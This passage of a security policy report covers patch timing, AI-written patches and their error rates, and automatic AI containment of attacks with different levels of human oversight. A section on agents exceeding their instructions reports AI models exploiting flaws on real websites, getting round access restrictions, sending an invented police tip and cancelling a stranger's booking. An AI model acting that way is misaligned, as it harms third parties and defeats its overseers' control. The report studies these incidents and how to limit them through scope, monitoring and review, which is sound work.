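Temporary protection can cut the attack risk while a company tests or waits. Suppose a firewall rule stops 90% of attacks on the exposed server. The remaining risk is then 0.2 units a day, the best wait becomes about one day, and the expected loss falls from 0.60 to 0.50. A rule that stops less than about 79% of attacks doesn't justify any extra wait, and companies seldom know the true percentage. Cloudflare, for example, was concerned that its React rule had gaps.

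Blocking helps much more when the repair will take time anyway. In the earlier worked example, a company with an automated inventory took 62 hours to patch. Leaving the server exposed for that long gives an expected loss of about 5.3 units, which the 90% rule reduces to about 0.6. The rule can itself be faulty. If it has a 1% chance of causing a 50-unit outage, it adds 0.5 units of expected loss. That is worth accepting to cover a 62-hour repair, but it is more than the 0.1 units saved by a one-day wait.

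The rule also has to arrive quickly. *REFN* (2025) estimates that writing and testing a network filter by hand takes at least three days and six hours, which is longer than CISA's shortest deadline. People have to work from the description of the flaw, study the attack traffic, and check that the filter lets ordinary traffic through. *REFN* describes a system that generates and deploys filters automatically in far less time. Without a similar system, most companies depend on a firewall supplier.

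Disconnecting a server stops all attacks from the internet but takes the service offline. If no patch exists, or the company can't install it yet, disconnecting makes sense when a day offline costs less than a day of attack risk (2 units in the example). If the patch is ready, disconnecting just to wait for reports of faults in it makes sense only when a day offline costs less than about 0.4 units.

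During a zero-day campaign, the daily chance of attack may be far higher than 0.2%. At 5%, the expected loss from a day online is 50 units, and many companies could justify taking a file-sharing site or remote-access server offline for a night. A hospital may be unable to take its patient records offline and would have to rely on filtering and close monitoring.

Beattie and colleagues left disconnection out of their model, arguing that a company that can do without a service probably shouldn't be running it, or should run it where a break-in would do little harm. That is too strict, because a company may manage without a service for a day but not for a month.

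Disconnecting also needs care if attackers may already be inside. According to Inside Privacy's summary, CISA's guidance calls for staff to begin containing affected systems between six and 24 hours after a flaw enters the catalogue, without destroying evidence or alerting the attacker too early. Taking the server off the network but leaving it on stops new attacks and keeps the data in its memory.

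## Patches written by AI

Companies can't install a patch until someone writes it. Much of the software they depend on is open source, and the maintainers who decide what goes into it are often volunteers. AI finds flaws faster than many of them can write fixes. AI systems can now write patches too, sometimes in under an hour, but someone still has to check whether each patch is correct.

### How an AI system repairs a flaw

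Google's OSS-Fuzz service tests open-source projects by fuzzing them, which means feeding them large numbers of malformed inputs until something crashes. Since July 2026 it has also proposed repairs, and *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) describes the process.

The system can use the crash to reproduce the flaw. It passes the details to CodeMender, an AI agent built by Google DeepMind, which explores several explanations at once to find the root cause, which may be far from the line where the program crashed. CodeMender then writes a patch. The system tests the patch in an isolated environment, checking that the program still builds, the crash has gone and the functional tests still pass. A Google engineer reviews the patch before it goes to the project's maintainers, who decide whether to merge it into the official code.

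Software could do all of this without a person. Google describes its engineers' review as a temporary measure during the trial. After that, only the maintainers will check the patches. A project could remove that check too by automatically merging any patch that passes its tests.

Suppose a program copies a visitor's name into a space that holds 64 characters, and crashes when the name is longer. An AI might repair it by making the sign-up page refuse long names. The original attack then fails and the tests pass, but another page that uses the same copying code is still open to attack. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) warns that a patch can pass every automated replay of the original attack and still leave the flaw reachable by another path. Expert review usually catches such patches, but it takes too much labour for today's backlogs.

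| Check | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Replay the original attack | Other inputs that reach the same flaw |
| Undo the patch and replay the attack | The same inputs, though it confirms that the patch is what stopped the attack |
| Run the project's own tests | Behaviour that nobody wrote a test for |
| Fuzz with variations on the attack | Attacks that look very different from the original |
| Ask another AI model whether the program still behaves the same | Mistakes that both models make |
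| Have an expert review the patch | Whatever a hurried reviewer overlooks |

AI-written patches for 23 flaws passed the first two checks in *The History Is the Detector* (2026). The median patch changed eight lines, and 21 of the patches changed only one file. However, only 11 of the flaws came from an independent project. The researchers also relied on the AI's own record of the test runs without repeating them, and they do not treat the result as a measure of whether the patches were correct.

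The software that runs the tests can be wrong too. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recommends keeping the result of every individual test, so that nobody mistakes a skipped test or a misread log for a pass.

### DARPA's contest

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for systems that find and patch flaws in open-source software. The rules prohibited human interaction and rewarded speed as well as accuracy, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company whose system came second. The final took place in August 2025.

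The finalists' systems found 54 of the organisers' planted flaws and patched 43. The average patch took 45 minutes, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The average cost of a successful task was about $152.

The published percentages differ. The presentation counted 70 planted flaws, so the systems found 77% and patched 61%. DARPA later gave 86% and 68%, which fit a total of 63. That is the number of challenges in *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, published by ARPA-H, the US health research agency that helped run the contest. DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws the systems found, but they patched 43 of the 54 they found, which is 80%. With either total, the systems did much better than in the semifinal a year earlier, when DARPA's figures were 37% found and 25% patched.

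The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They supplied patches for 11, all in Java programs. They supplied none for the six flaws in C programs, although C is where memory errors like the 64-character example occur.

DARPA then offered the seven finalists $1.4 million to find and fix flaws in important software and to work with its maintainers. They had found 83 flaws by the time the programme ended in March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

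### From contest to everyday use

CodeMender had 72 security fixes accepted into open-source projects, one of which has 4.5 million lines of code, in its first six months, according to TechRadar's *DeepMind's latest AI tool wants to detect and repair software vulnerabilities*. Google DeepMind (2025) had researchers review every patch before submitting it, so the total reflects their work as well as the agent's. The acceptance rate is unknown without the number of patches submitted.

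Anthropic's tools also leave a person to decide whether to apply a patch. Claude Code Security, released as a preview in February 2026, suggests patches but applies none without approval, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic adds AI vulnerability scanning to Claude Code*. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that companies had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Security, the successor to Claude Code Security.

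Open-source projects have moved much more slowly. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 of them. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629, about one in eight of those reported (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic attributes the difference to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a private disclosure process.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a still lower count of 217 fixes, because it includes only the entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed. Neither number covers everything. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger doesn't record cases where partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly patch their own products.

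### How often the patches are wrong

1Password, which makes a password manager, took Glasswing and OpenAI's Project Daybreak as signs that the industry was turning to AI for repairs, and tested how good the repairs were. For 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), researchers had ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write 6,480 patches for six recently disclosed flaws. They threw out 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the official fix. The remaining 6,080 divided as follows:

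- 26.0% fixed the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered.
- 20.1% fixed the flaw but changed how the program behaved, for example by rejecting valid input.
- 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both.

The researchers had expected more than 67% of the patches to be clean. The share was 31% with carefully checked guidance on the flaw and its fix, and 15% with wrong guidance. When one AI system finds a flaw and another repairs it, a mistaken diagnosis could therefore lead to a faulty repair.

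More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile, because they blocked the path to the dangerous code without making the code safe. One of the six flaws was in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, where a component would run instructions hidden in a user's input. Both models often filtered out particular characters instead of replacing the component with a restricted one, which was the sound repair. eSecurity Planet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* quotes 1Password's Keith Hoodlet as saying that about 17% of the clean patches dealt with the root cause. He probably meant 17% of all the patches, which is roughly what remains of the 26% after removing a third.

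1Password tested the models under harsh conditions. It chose flaws whose fixes needed changes in several places, and ran the models at default settings with cost limits. It accepts that these constraints may have held the models back. Results also varied a lot from one flaw to another. Newer models should do better, as they have before. In *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, models from September 2025 made better repairs than models from October 2024, though people still had to check the repairs.

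Replaying the attack against each AI-written patch is a simple check that would remove many of the bad ones. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) tested 319 such patches, of which 79 (24.8%) were fully correct. By its scores, only about 80 stopped the attack, and nearly all of those also kept the program working, so replaying the attack would have rejected almost all of the failures. Running only the project's ordinary tests would have done much worse, because 10.3% of the patches worked normally but left the program vulnerable. These make up about three in ten of the patches that would have passed the ordinary tests.

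*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) studied flaws in software that acts on a language model's output. On average, 72.3% of the AI-written patches passed either the security tests or the functional tests, but not both. Between 11.3% and 24.8% of the failures blocked the attack by breaking legitimate functionality.

Replaying one attack is not enough to test a patch. *P2Patch* (2026) treats each accepted patch as a new target. An AI attacker looks for another way to exploit the same flaw, and if it finds one, the next version of the patch must block that too. In 41% of runs across 101 past vulnerabilities, the attacker got around a patch that had already been accepted. Repeating the process raised the share of separate test attacks that the final patch blocked from 78% to 85% on one measure and from 42% to 63% on another, though many attacks still got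 through.

People write incomplete patches too. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) lists several, including one in PyYAML, a common Python component, where the first fix missed a flaw that later let attackers run code. Li and Paxson's study of human security fixes found much lower error rates than 1Password's 53.9%, but the figures are not comparable, because Li and Paxson counted fixes that developers had already accepted, while 1Password counted first drafts. A useful comparison would look at AI and human patches that had been through the same review.

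### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Maintainers may not want a patch even if it is correct. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers reviewed AI-written changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, and would have rejected about half. The AI agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not respond to comments as a human developer would. METR does not regard the result as a fixed limit on what agents can do.

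Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent, built a benchmark around the same question. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers wrote the grading criteria, and a change that fails any essential criterion scores zero. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the tasks are real, difficult issues from open-source projects, and the criteria cover correct behaviour, damage to existing features, style and project conventions. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%, in the comparison Anthropic published in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

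The two results measure different things. METR's half is a share of changes that had already passed their tests, while Cognition's 49.1% is a score over all of its tasks, which it chose to be hard. Most of these tasks are not security repairs, and a patch can close a flaw while ignoring a project's naming conventions. For security patches, the score is a better guide to how much work is left for the reviewer than to how many patches are unsafe.

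### The queue for review

Maintainers were short of time before AI started to write patches. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, said in an October 2026 talk that after curl stopped paying for bug reports, worthless reports became rare but good ones kept arriving in large numbers. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes them as easy to generate, hard to process and rarely accompanied by a fix. Each takes hours or days to assess, better reports take longer, and several people using the same tools often report the same bug. Once Stenberg has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick.

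An AI that writes patches would save curl little time, because the project's slow step is deciding whether a bug is a security problem at all. VulnCheck looked at 34 published reports that curl had received from Anthropic's scanner for open-source projects. Curl had found that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to assess nine. Outside security firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed for Anthropic to be valid, but about 63% of the reports that maintainers received had not gone through that review.

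Other projects can't write patches as fast as flaws are reported to them. Anthropic wrote in May that some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches, and that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. AI-written patches could help these projects if enough of them are good.

Suppose a maintainer needs *w* hours to write a fix and *r* hours to review an AI's version, and a share *p* of the AI's patches are good enough to merge. If the patch is bad, the maintainer has lost the *r* hours and still has to write the fix. The AI saves time only when *p* is greater than *r*/*w*. For a fix that takes nine hours to write and three to review, more than a third of the patches have to be good. At 1Password's 26%, the maintainer would spend about 9.7 hours on an average flaw instead of nine. At 70% it would be 5.7. A fix that takes an hour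 to write and half an hour to review needs more than half of the patches to be good. (A bad patch may still contain something useful, so the true thresholds are probably a little lower.)

Kilian and Ingram say that many maintainers have received AI-written patches that took more effort to review than they were worth. Google's system now checks each project's rules first and sends nothing to projects that ban AI-written code.

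A survey by the Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, found that poor AI-written contributions hit large projects hardest and that their maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). In *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026), contributors to the computing society ACM warn that coding tools add review work at projects with no reliable funding. Anthropic has put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security, some of it for patching (The Next Web, 2026). These credits pay for AI, but they don't give volunteers more time to review.

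The people who find flaws can do more of the checking. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. A small team might manage that number, which averages about 16 per project.

### When to merge without review

A maintainer who can't keep up with reports may be tempted to merge any AI-written patch that passes the tests, which closes the report even if the flaw remains. SRLabs, a security firm, says that teams that receive many automated reports start trying to reduce the number of reports rather than the risk.

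There is a reasonable case for merging AI-written patches automatically. Most of the flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source projects are still unpatched, and a decent patch now may be better than a perfect one that nobody has time to write. Delay is also riskier now that AI speeds up exploits, so Anil Madhavapeddy wants projects to patch and release sooner, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026).

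The argument for releasing AI-written patches quickly is strongest when attackers are already using the flaw. A patch that stops their attack helps at once, even if it misses another route. But many flaws that AI finds are known only to the finder. A bad patch for one of these can leave users worse off than no patch, because attackers can use it to locate the flaw and it still leaves a way in. A few days of review seem worth the delay for these flaws.

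Finders can be less sure than before how long a flaw will stay secret. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that others are finding and fixing the same flaws first. If VulnCheck is right, attackers with similar tools could find them too. It is reasonable for a review to take days, but months may be too long.

Whether to merge a patch automatically should depend as much on the kind of fix as on its urgency. Automatic merging suits an easily reversed change of a few lines to one file in a project with thorough tests, when the flaw causes a crash that a machine can reproduce. Even then, the system should attack the patched program in new ways before merging, since replaying the original attack would miss the bypasses that *P2Patch* found. A company has more freedom with software that only it runs, because it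 can try the patch on a few servers and withdraw it, whereas a release of a library that thousands of other programs use is hard to recall.

Fixes to logins, permissions, encryption and business rules need a person. Errors in these areas rarely crash anything, and tests can't check who should have access unless someone has written that down. SRLabs thinks business logic is the biggest gap, because AI-written code often comes without a human explanation of what it should do. Changes that span several files also need a person, given how the models did on 1Password's six flaws.

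If attackers are already using a flaw in this second group and no reviewer is free, a project could merge the AI's patch straight away and review it afterwards. It should keep the flaw marked as open until that review is done, or customers will believe they have finished a repair that nobody has checked.

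## AI systems that contain attacks without waiting for approval

A patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside, but AI systems can now cut the intruder off without asking a person first. This is the most intrusive form of AI-run defence, meaning the use of AI systems to find, judge, fix or contain security problems with little or no human approval. It is more intrusive than AI-written patching because a bad containment decision locks someone out of a computer at once, whereas a maintainer can hold back a bad patch.

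### From signal to action

Containment software collects signals, such as a login from an unfamiliar device or a program that nobody in the company has run before, and judges whether together they point to an attack. If they do, it usually isolates a machine from the network, disables an account or blocks traffic to an outside address. If the judgement was wrong, someone has to undo the action.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested such systems on a simulated company network modelled on Google's published designs. In one run, the network produced about 422,000 events a day. Ordinary detection software picked out 4,732 signals and combined them into 85 alerts. A language model then judged each alert in about one or six seconds, depending on the model. Because the language model receives only these alerts, attacks that the detection software misses never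 reach it.

Undoing a containment action takes planning too. Reconnecting a laptop is quick, but someone has to notice the mistake, and a person whose account is disabled can't report it by email. Some harm remains after the action is reversed, such as a missed payroll deadline.

People can control such a system to different degrees:

- **Advice:** the AI gathers evidence and suggests an action, and a person carries it out.
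- **Approval:** the AI prepares the action and waits for a person to agree.
- **Veto:** the AI announces the action and carries it out after a few minutes unless a person objects.
- **Review afterwards:** the AI acts at once, and a person checks the decision later.

A company can choose a different level of automation for each kind of action. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) proposes a design for an AI system that helps security staff. The system gathers evidence automatically, which changes nothing, but a person must approve any change to a system's configuration. It also tests a proposed containment on a simplified copy of the network to see whether it would make other systems fail.

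### How fast attackers move

The most quoted argument for acting without approval is that defenders now have 22 seconds to respond. According to Kutscher, that was the median time in 2025 between one criminal group's first access to a victim and the hand-off to a second group, which often installs ransomware. In 2022 the median was more than eight hours. It fell because the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the original break-in, instead of arranging a sale afterwards.

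When one group of attackers hands off access to another, the damage usually comes afterward. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations involved a hand-off. In one of them, about 70 minutes passed before the second group became active on the network. It then destroyed backups and installed ransomware. Isolating the first machine within an hour would probably have prevented that.

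Still, defenders no longer have hours before a minor infection becomes serious. Kutscher advises them to treat routine malware alerts as signs of a second, worse intrusion.

Breakout time, the time an attacker takes to get from the first machine to another, is a better measure of how long defenders have, because after that they have to clean up several machines instead of one. CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average for criminal groups at 29 minutes in 2025 and calls this a 65% increase in speed, which implies about 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. In another intrusion, attackers began copying data out within four minutes, according to SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026). Attackers' AI agents may shorten these times further.

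In Canale's simulation, people who reviewed every alert contained attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes, almost exactly the average breakout time. Automatic containment took 8.9 minutes. If real staff and attackers behaved like this, people would often contain attacks too late, while the automatic system would usually act in time. The comparison is rough because it sets simulated staff against an average from real break-ins.

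A faster response helps only after an attack is detected. The median intrusion that Mandiant investigated in 2025 went unnoticed for 14 days, and even organisations that found the intruder themselves took about nine days, so responding 20 minutes sooner makes little difference. Automatic containment is most useful against criminals who move fast and set off alarms early, as ransomware groups often do. Ransomware was involved in 13% of Mandiant's investigations.

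### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's systems record 10 million events a day, of which 10 are attacks. Its detector catches all 10 but also raises a false alarm on 0.01% of the rest, or about 1,000 events. If the system acted on every alarm, about 99 of every 100 actions would hit a legitimate user.

Catching more attacks can't fix this, because there are only 10 to catch. The company has to reduce false alarms, and a tenfold cut would still leave 100 for every 10 attacks.

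The system could also act only when a second, different signal agrees. Suppose the second signal confirms 80% of the attacks and 1% of the false alarms, and requiring very high confidence then removes some of the remaining alerts.

| When the system acts | Attacks contained | Legitimate users hit | Correct actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| On every alarm | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| When a second signal agrees | 8 | 10 | 44% |
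| When a second signal agrees and confidence is very high | 6 | 2 | 75% |

These invented numbers hold only if the two signals make different mistakes. An engineer who logs in at midnight to fix an outage may trigger both. If the second signal confirmed 10% of the false alarms instead of 1%, the system would act against 100 legitimate users to contain eight attacks.

How sure the system needs to be depends on how much harm a wrong action would do. If containing an attack prevents a loss of *H* and a wrongful action causes a loss of *C*, acting is worthwhile when the chance that the alarm is real is greater than *C*/(*C* + *H*). Suppose an attack causes a loss of 1,000 units, as in the earlier waiting example. Wrongly isolating a laptop for an hour might cause a loss of one unit, so the system should act if the alarm has more than about a 0.1% chance of being real. The threshold rises to about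 33% for a payment server if wrongly shutting it down would cause a loss of 500 units. For the server, acting on every alarm would cause very large losses, and the strictest rule in the table gives the best result.

For the laptop, the same sum favours isolating on every alarm, but it leaves out staff time and the effect on users. If each wrongful isolation takes staff five minutes to undo, 1,000 of them a day would take 83 hours of work. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which describes a detector for unapproved AI agents on company computers, notes that a false alarm takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time, but interrupts an innocent person when the response goes straight to the user. It predicts that users would stop trusting such a detector within a day if it kept interrupting routine work.

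A confidence requirement also works only if a model's stated confidence reflects how likely its answer is to be correct. Two of the small models that Canale trained gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, so a rule that required 0.9 stopped nothing. A company can check stated confidence against past cases with known outcomes before relying on it.

### What trials have found

Most figures on AI in security work come from companies that sell it. An exception is *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), a 14-month study of a large university's security operations centre, the team that watches its systems for attacks. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts and built an AI assistant that investigated alerts and drafted reports. The assistant could look things up but not change anything, so a failed investigation wasted only time.

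In the last four months, six experienced analysts used the assistant on 108 alerts. The three who used it most saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time. One of them closed alerts in a median of 7.6 minutes, compared with the analyst's own estimate of about 15 minutes by hand. The evidence for another of the three was less clear. The estimated savings are rough because nobody had timed the manual work and the analysts chose which alerts to give the assistant.

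In the same study, the analysts kept at least part of the assistant's text in 91% of their reports. In 34 of the 108 cases, though, they deleted the action it recommended and recommended none, in two of them because someone had already taken that action. They never added a stronger action than the assistant had proposed. If the assistant had been able to act on its own, it could have taken about 30 actions that an experienced analyst thought unnecessary, although nobody checked independently who was right.

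Many of the disagreements arose because the analysts had local knowledge that the assistant lacked. The assistant was unsure about 40 alerts, and the analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 concerned the same tunnel service, which makes a program on someone's own computer reachable from the internet. Such tunnels might be alarming on a company network, but students set them up all the time, which the assistant couldn't have learned from any of its tools.

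Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested Microsoft's own product in a more controlled way. In the study, 167 professional analysts each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Analysts who had the AI agent's help found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without it. That figure assumes that analysts skip every email the agent considers harmless and that the agent makes no mistakes. It made none on the 93 emails in the sample. When Bono assumed a less accurate agent and a higher share of malicious emails, the figure fell to 3.1 times. About four-fifths of the gain came from analysts not having to review harmless emails, and the rest from the agent's verdicts and explanations.

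Neither study measured wrongful lockouts, because neither AI system could lock anyone out, but Canale's simulation did measure them. In that simulation, human review of every alert contained 32 of 73 attacks. Automatic containment was three times as fast and cut reviews from 76 a day to six, but it contained only 17 attacks because the model misclassified real attacks as harmless and closed their alerts.

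The automatic system took 16 actions a day, and two of them hit legitimate activity, such as an engineer handling an incident. Raising the required confidence from 80% to 95% only cut wrongful actions to 1.3 a day. The error rate was one in eight in a simulated network that suffered dozens of attacks a day. If a real company had one attack a week and the same two wrongful actions a day, about 14 of every 15 actions would be wrong.

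Canale got better results by deciding in advance what the model could dismiss. Fixed rules sent the most dangerous alerts straight to people, and the model could dismiss others only when it was at least 90% confident. In three simulated networks, the software detected 127 attacks, and the rules sent 102 of them to people. Google's Gemini 4 judged the other 25 and dismissed none. In three new networks, it dismissed four attacks. The system did much worse on kinds of attack that Canale had kept out of its tuning, detecting 17% of those attacks.

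### When an AI agent exceeds its instructions

Attackers can also try to mislead an AI defender through the information it reads, so that it ignores them or acts against the wrong person.

An AI agent can go wrong without an attacker's involvement. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes cases in which the company's Claude models took actions on real websites that they should not have taken. In some, a model used a flaw in a server's software to run commands on it. In others, a model worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee, or it submitted a sensitive form. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal effect. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026)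 reports that one model sent an invented tip to the police and that Anthropic cut off web access in all its internal tests.

More serious incidents occurred when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

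TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* describes a smaller experiment in which the security company Aikido gave an AI agent access to a simulated gym's booking system. The agent got around the limit on how early people could book in nine of 10 runs. In two runs it cancelled another customer's reservation, a harm closer to a wrongful lockout.

These agents were not defending a network, and most of the incidents happened in tests, some with safeguards switched off, so they don't show how often a defensive agent would overstep. But they show that a capable agent may treat a restriction as an obstacle to finishing its task. An agent that can disable accounts could do harm this way, for example if it is told to stop an intruder but leave the payroll server alone, and the intruder is on that server.

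It is safer to give the agent no credentials for the payroll server. A separate program can also check each action before it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

### Whether human approval is a real check

How well human approval works as a safeguard depends on how many requests the person gets. In the base-rate example, someone who spent 30 seconds on each of the 1,010 alarms would need more than eight hours a day. Someone who rejected them all without reading would be right 99% of the time but would let every attack continue. Once the second signal has cut the number to 18, a person can examine each one properly.

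Bono's trial shows that an AI's opinion can affect people's decisions even when they have time to think. Bono deliberately made some of the agent's verdicts wrong. When the agent labelled a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw this verdict missed the danger 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working without the agent. Labelling a harmless email malicious had no clear effect. Analysts agreed with the agent 54% of the time, but unaided analysts made the same mistake 48% of the time, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

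In the second result, analysts approved about half of the false accusations. Bono reasonably takes this as a sign that they don't rubber-stamp accusations. But if the same rate held for containment, requiring a person to approve each action would prevent only about half of the wrongful lockouts, and it would delay the response to every real attack. This estimate is rough because the trial used only five emails of this kind and did not test lockouts.

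Someone who approves containment requests also sees only the alerts that the AI judged to be real, so any attacks it dismissed stay hidden. Bono recommends leaving the dismissed emails unread, because analysts tend to agree with the agent. A company could instead have people review a random sample without showing them the AI's verdict. This would measure how often the AI is wrong but would catch few attacks in time. If the AI dismissed 1,000 alerts a day and two were real attacks, a daily sample of 50 would include a real attack about once every ten days.

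Approval works better when the person can check the evidence quickly. The university analysts hardly used their assistant until it attached screenshots of the pages it had consulted. In the last four weeks of the study, they used it on about 48% of alerts. Even so, they caught one web address the assistant had invented only because an analyst asked where it came from. Banstola and colleagues point out that analysts used the assistant unofficially and at their own risk, which probably made them careful. That caution may fade if managers formally adopt such a tool.

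### Limits that don't depend on approval

A company can limit the harm from wrong decisions in ways that don't require a person to be awake and paying attention.

| Limit | What it does | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Can stop a wrongful action before it happens | Too many requests, tired reviewers, fast attacks |
| Scope | Keeps the AI away from certain machines and actions | Attacks on the machines it can't touch |
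| Reversibility | Shortens the harm from a mistake | Services that can't stop even briefly |
| Logging | Lets people find and correct mistakes later | Prevents nothing, and needs someone to read the logs |

A limit on scope can restrict how many actions a system takes as well as which machines it acts on. If a faulty rule suddenly matches 5,000 laptops, a system allowed to isolate only 20 an hour does little damage before someone notices. Staged rollouts limit damage in the same way. But a real attack on hundreds of machines would also reach the limit, so a person has to be available to raise it.

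Attackers often target the machines that a company most wants to exempt from automatic isolation. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now go after backup systems and the servers that manage logins. An AI system that is allowed to isolate only laptops can stop an intruder who is still on one, but not an intruder who has reached those servers. A company can let the system take a narrower action on the servers, such as suspending one administrator's session, and have it call a person for anything more.

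Reversible actions can also expire automatically, so that an innocent user regains access even if nobody reads the complaint. The drawback is that an intruder also regains access if nobody reads the alert. Half of the human reviews in Canale's simulation took longer than 28.7 minutes, so a half-hour isolation would often end before the review was finished. Two hours would allow more time, and overnight the isolation could last until a person has reviewed it.

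Logs are useful only if someone searches them well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. A search of about 141,000 records found three cases in July but missed the fourth, which dated from January and came to light only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no others as serious. A company that reviews its AI's decisions afterwards could also take months to find a wrongful action, unless the person it affected complains first.

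Automatically isolating staff laptops for a short time, with a cap on the number of machines, seems reasonable because a mistake interrupts someone's work for an hour, while a correct decision can stop an attack before it spreads. The case for automation is much weaker for a hospital's records system, where a wrongful shutdown could harm patients and the lost hours can't be recovered. A person should make that decision, which means paying someone to be on call overnight.

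## Small organisations and the deadlines

Most small organisations can't pay someone to be on call overnight, and many employ nobody to look after their computers during the day either. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), commissioned by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is based on interviews that the research company Ipsos held with the person most responsible for cyber security at each of 2,112 businesses. In businesses with fewer than 10 staff, that person was usually the owner, the chief executive or another senior manager, and only 3% worked in an IT role. In businesses with 10 to 49 staff, it was most often an office manager.

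A hypothetical clinic has ten computers, one router and a booking program from a small software company. On a Friday evening the router's maker releases a patch for a flaw that attackers are already using, and CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue. Nobody at the clinic sees the news, and because the clinic has no list of its equipment, a receptionist who did see it might not know that it concerned the clinic's router. The clinic also has no second router for testing the patch. On Monday the software company mentions the flaw, and on Thursday a contractor installs the patch after the last patient leaves. If the clinic had to follow CISA's three-day deadline, it would have missed it by three days, but it would have met a 14-day deadline.

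### What small organisations have in place

Few small organisations have the basics that the deadlines assume. The table shows the share of UK organisations with each measure, from DSIT's survey.

| Measure | All businesses | Medium (50 to 249 staff) | Large (250 or more) | Charities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of critical equipment and data | 29% | 59% | 70% | 29% |
| Policy to install security updates within 14 days | 34% | 56% | 73% | 20% |
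| Formal plan for responding to an attack | 25% | 57% | 76% | 19% |
| Outside cyber security provider | 48% | 70% | 42% | 25% |

The figures for all businesses mostly describe very small ones, because about 81% of UK businesses with employees have fewer than 10. Having a policy is also a poor predictor of how quickly a firm patches. A shop with no policy may still patch within 14 days because its laptops update themselves overnight, and a company may ignore the policy it has.

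Medium-sized businesses are the most likely to pay an outside provider to handle their security. About 70% do, compared with 64% of businesses with 10 to 49 staff, 44% of those with fewer than 10 and 42% of large companies. Large companies probably use providers less because they have their own security staff, while the smallest firms may not be able to afford one.

Most of the attacks these firms notice are unrelated to patching. In the survey, 43% of businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the previous year, and 38% had received phishing messages, which try to trick staff into giving something away. About 1% reported ransomware. Asked about their most disruptive incident, at least half put its cost at £0, and about one in 20 put it above £4,000. An owner with that experience has little reason to spend money on patching. But an intruder who gets in through an unpatched router is much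 harder to notice than a phishing email, so the survey probably undercounts such attacks. It also predates the 2026 attacks with AI-built exploits, since Ipsos did the interviews between August and December 2025.

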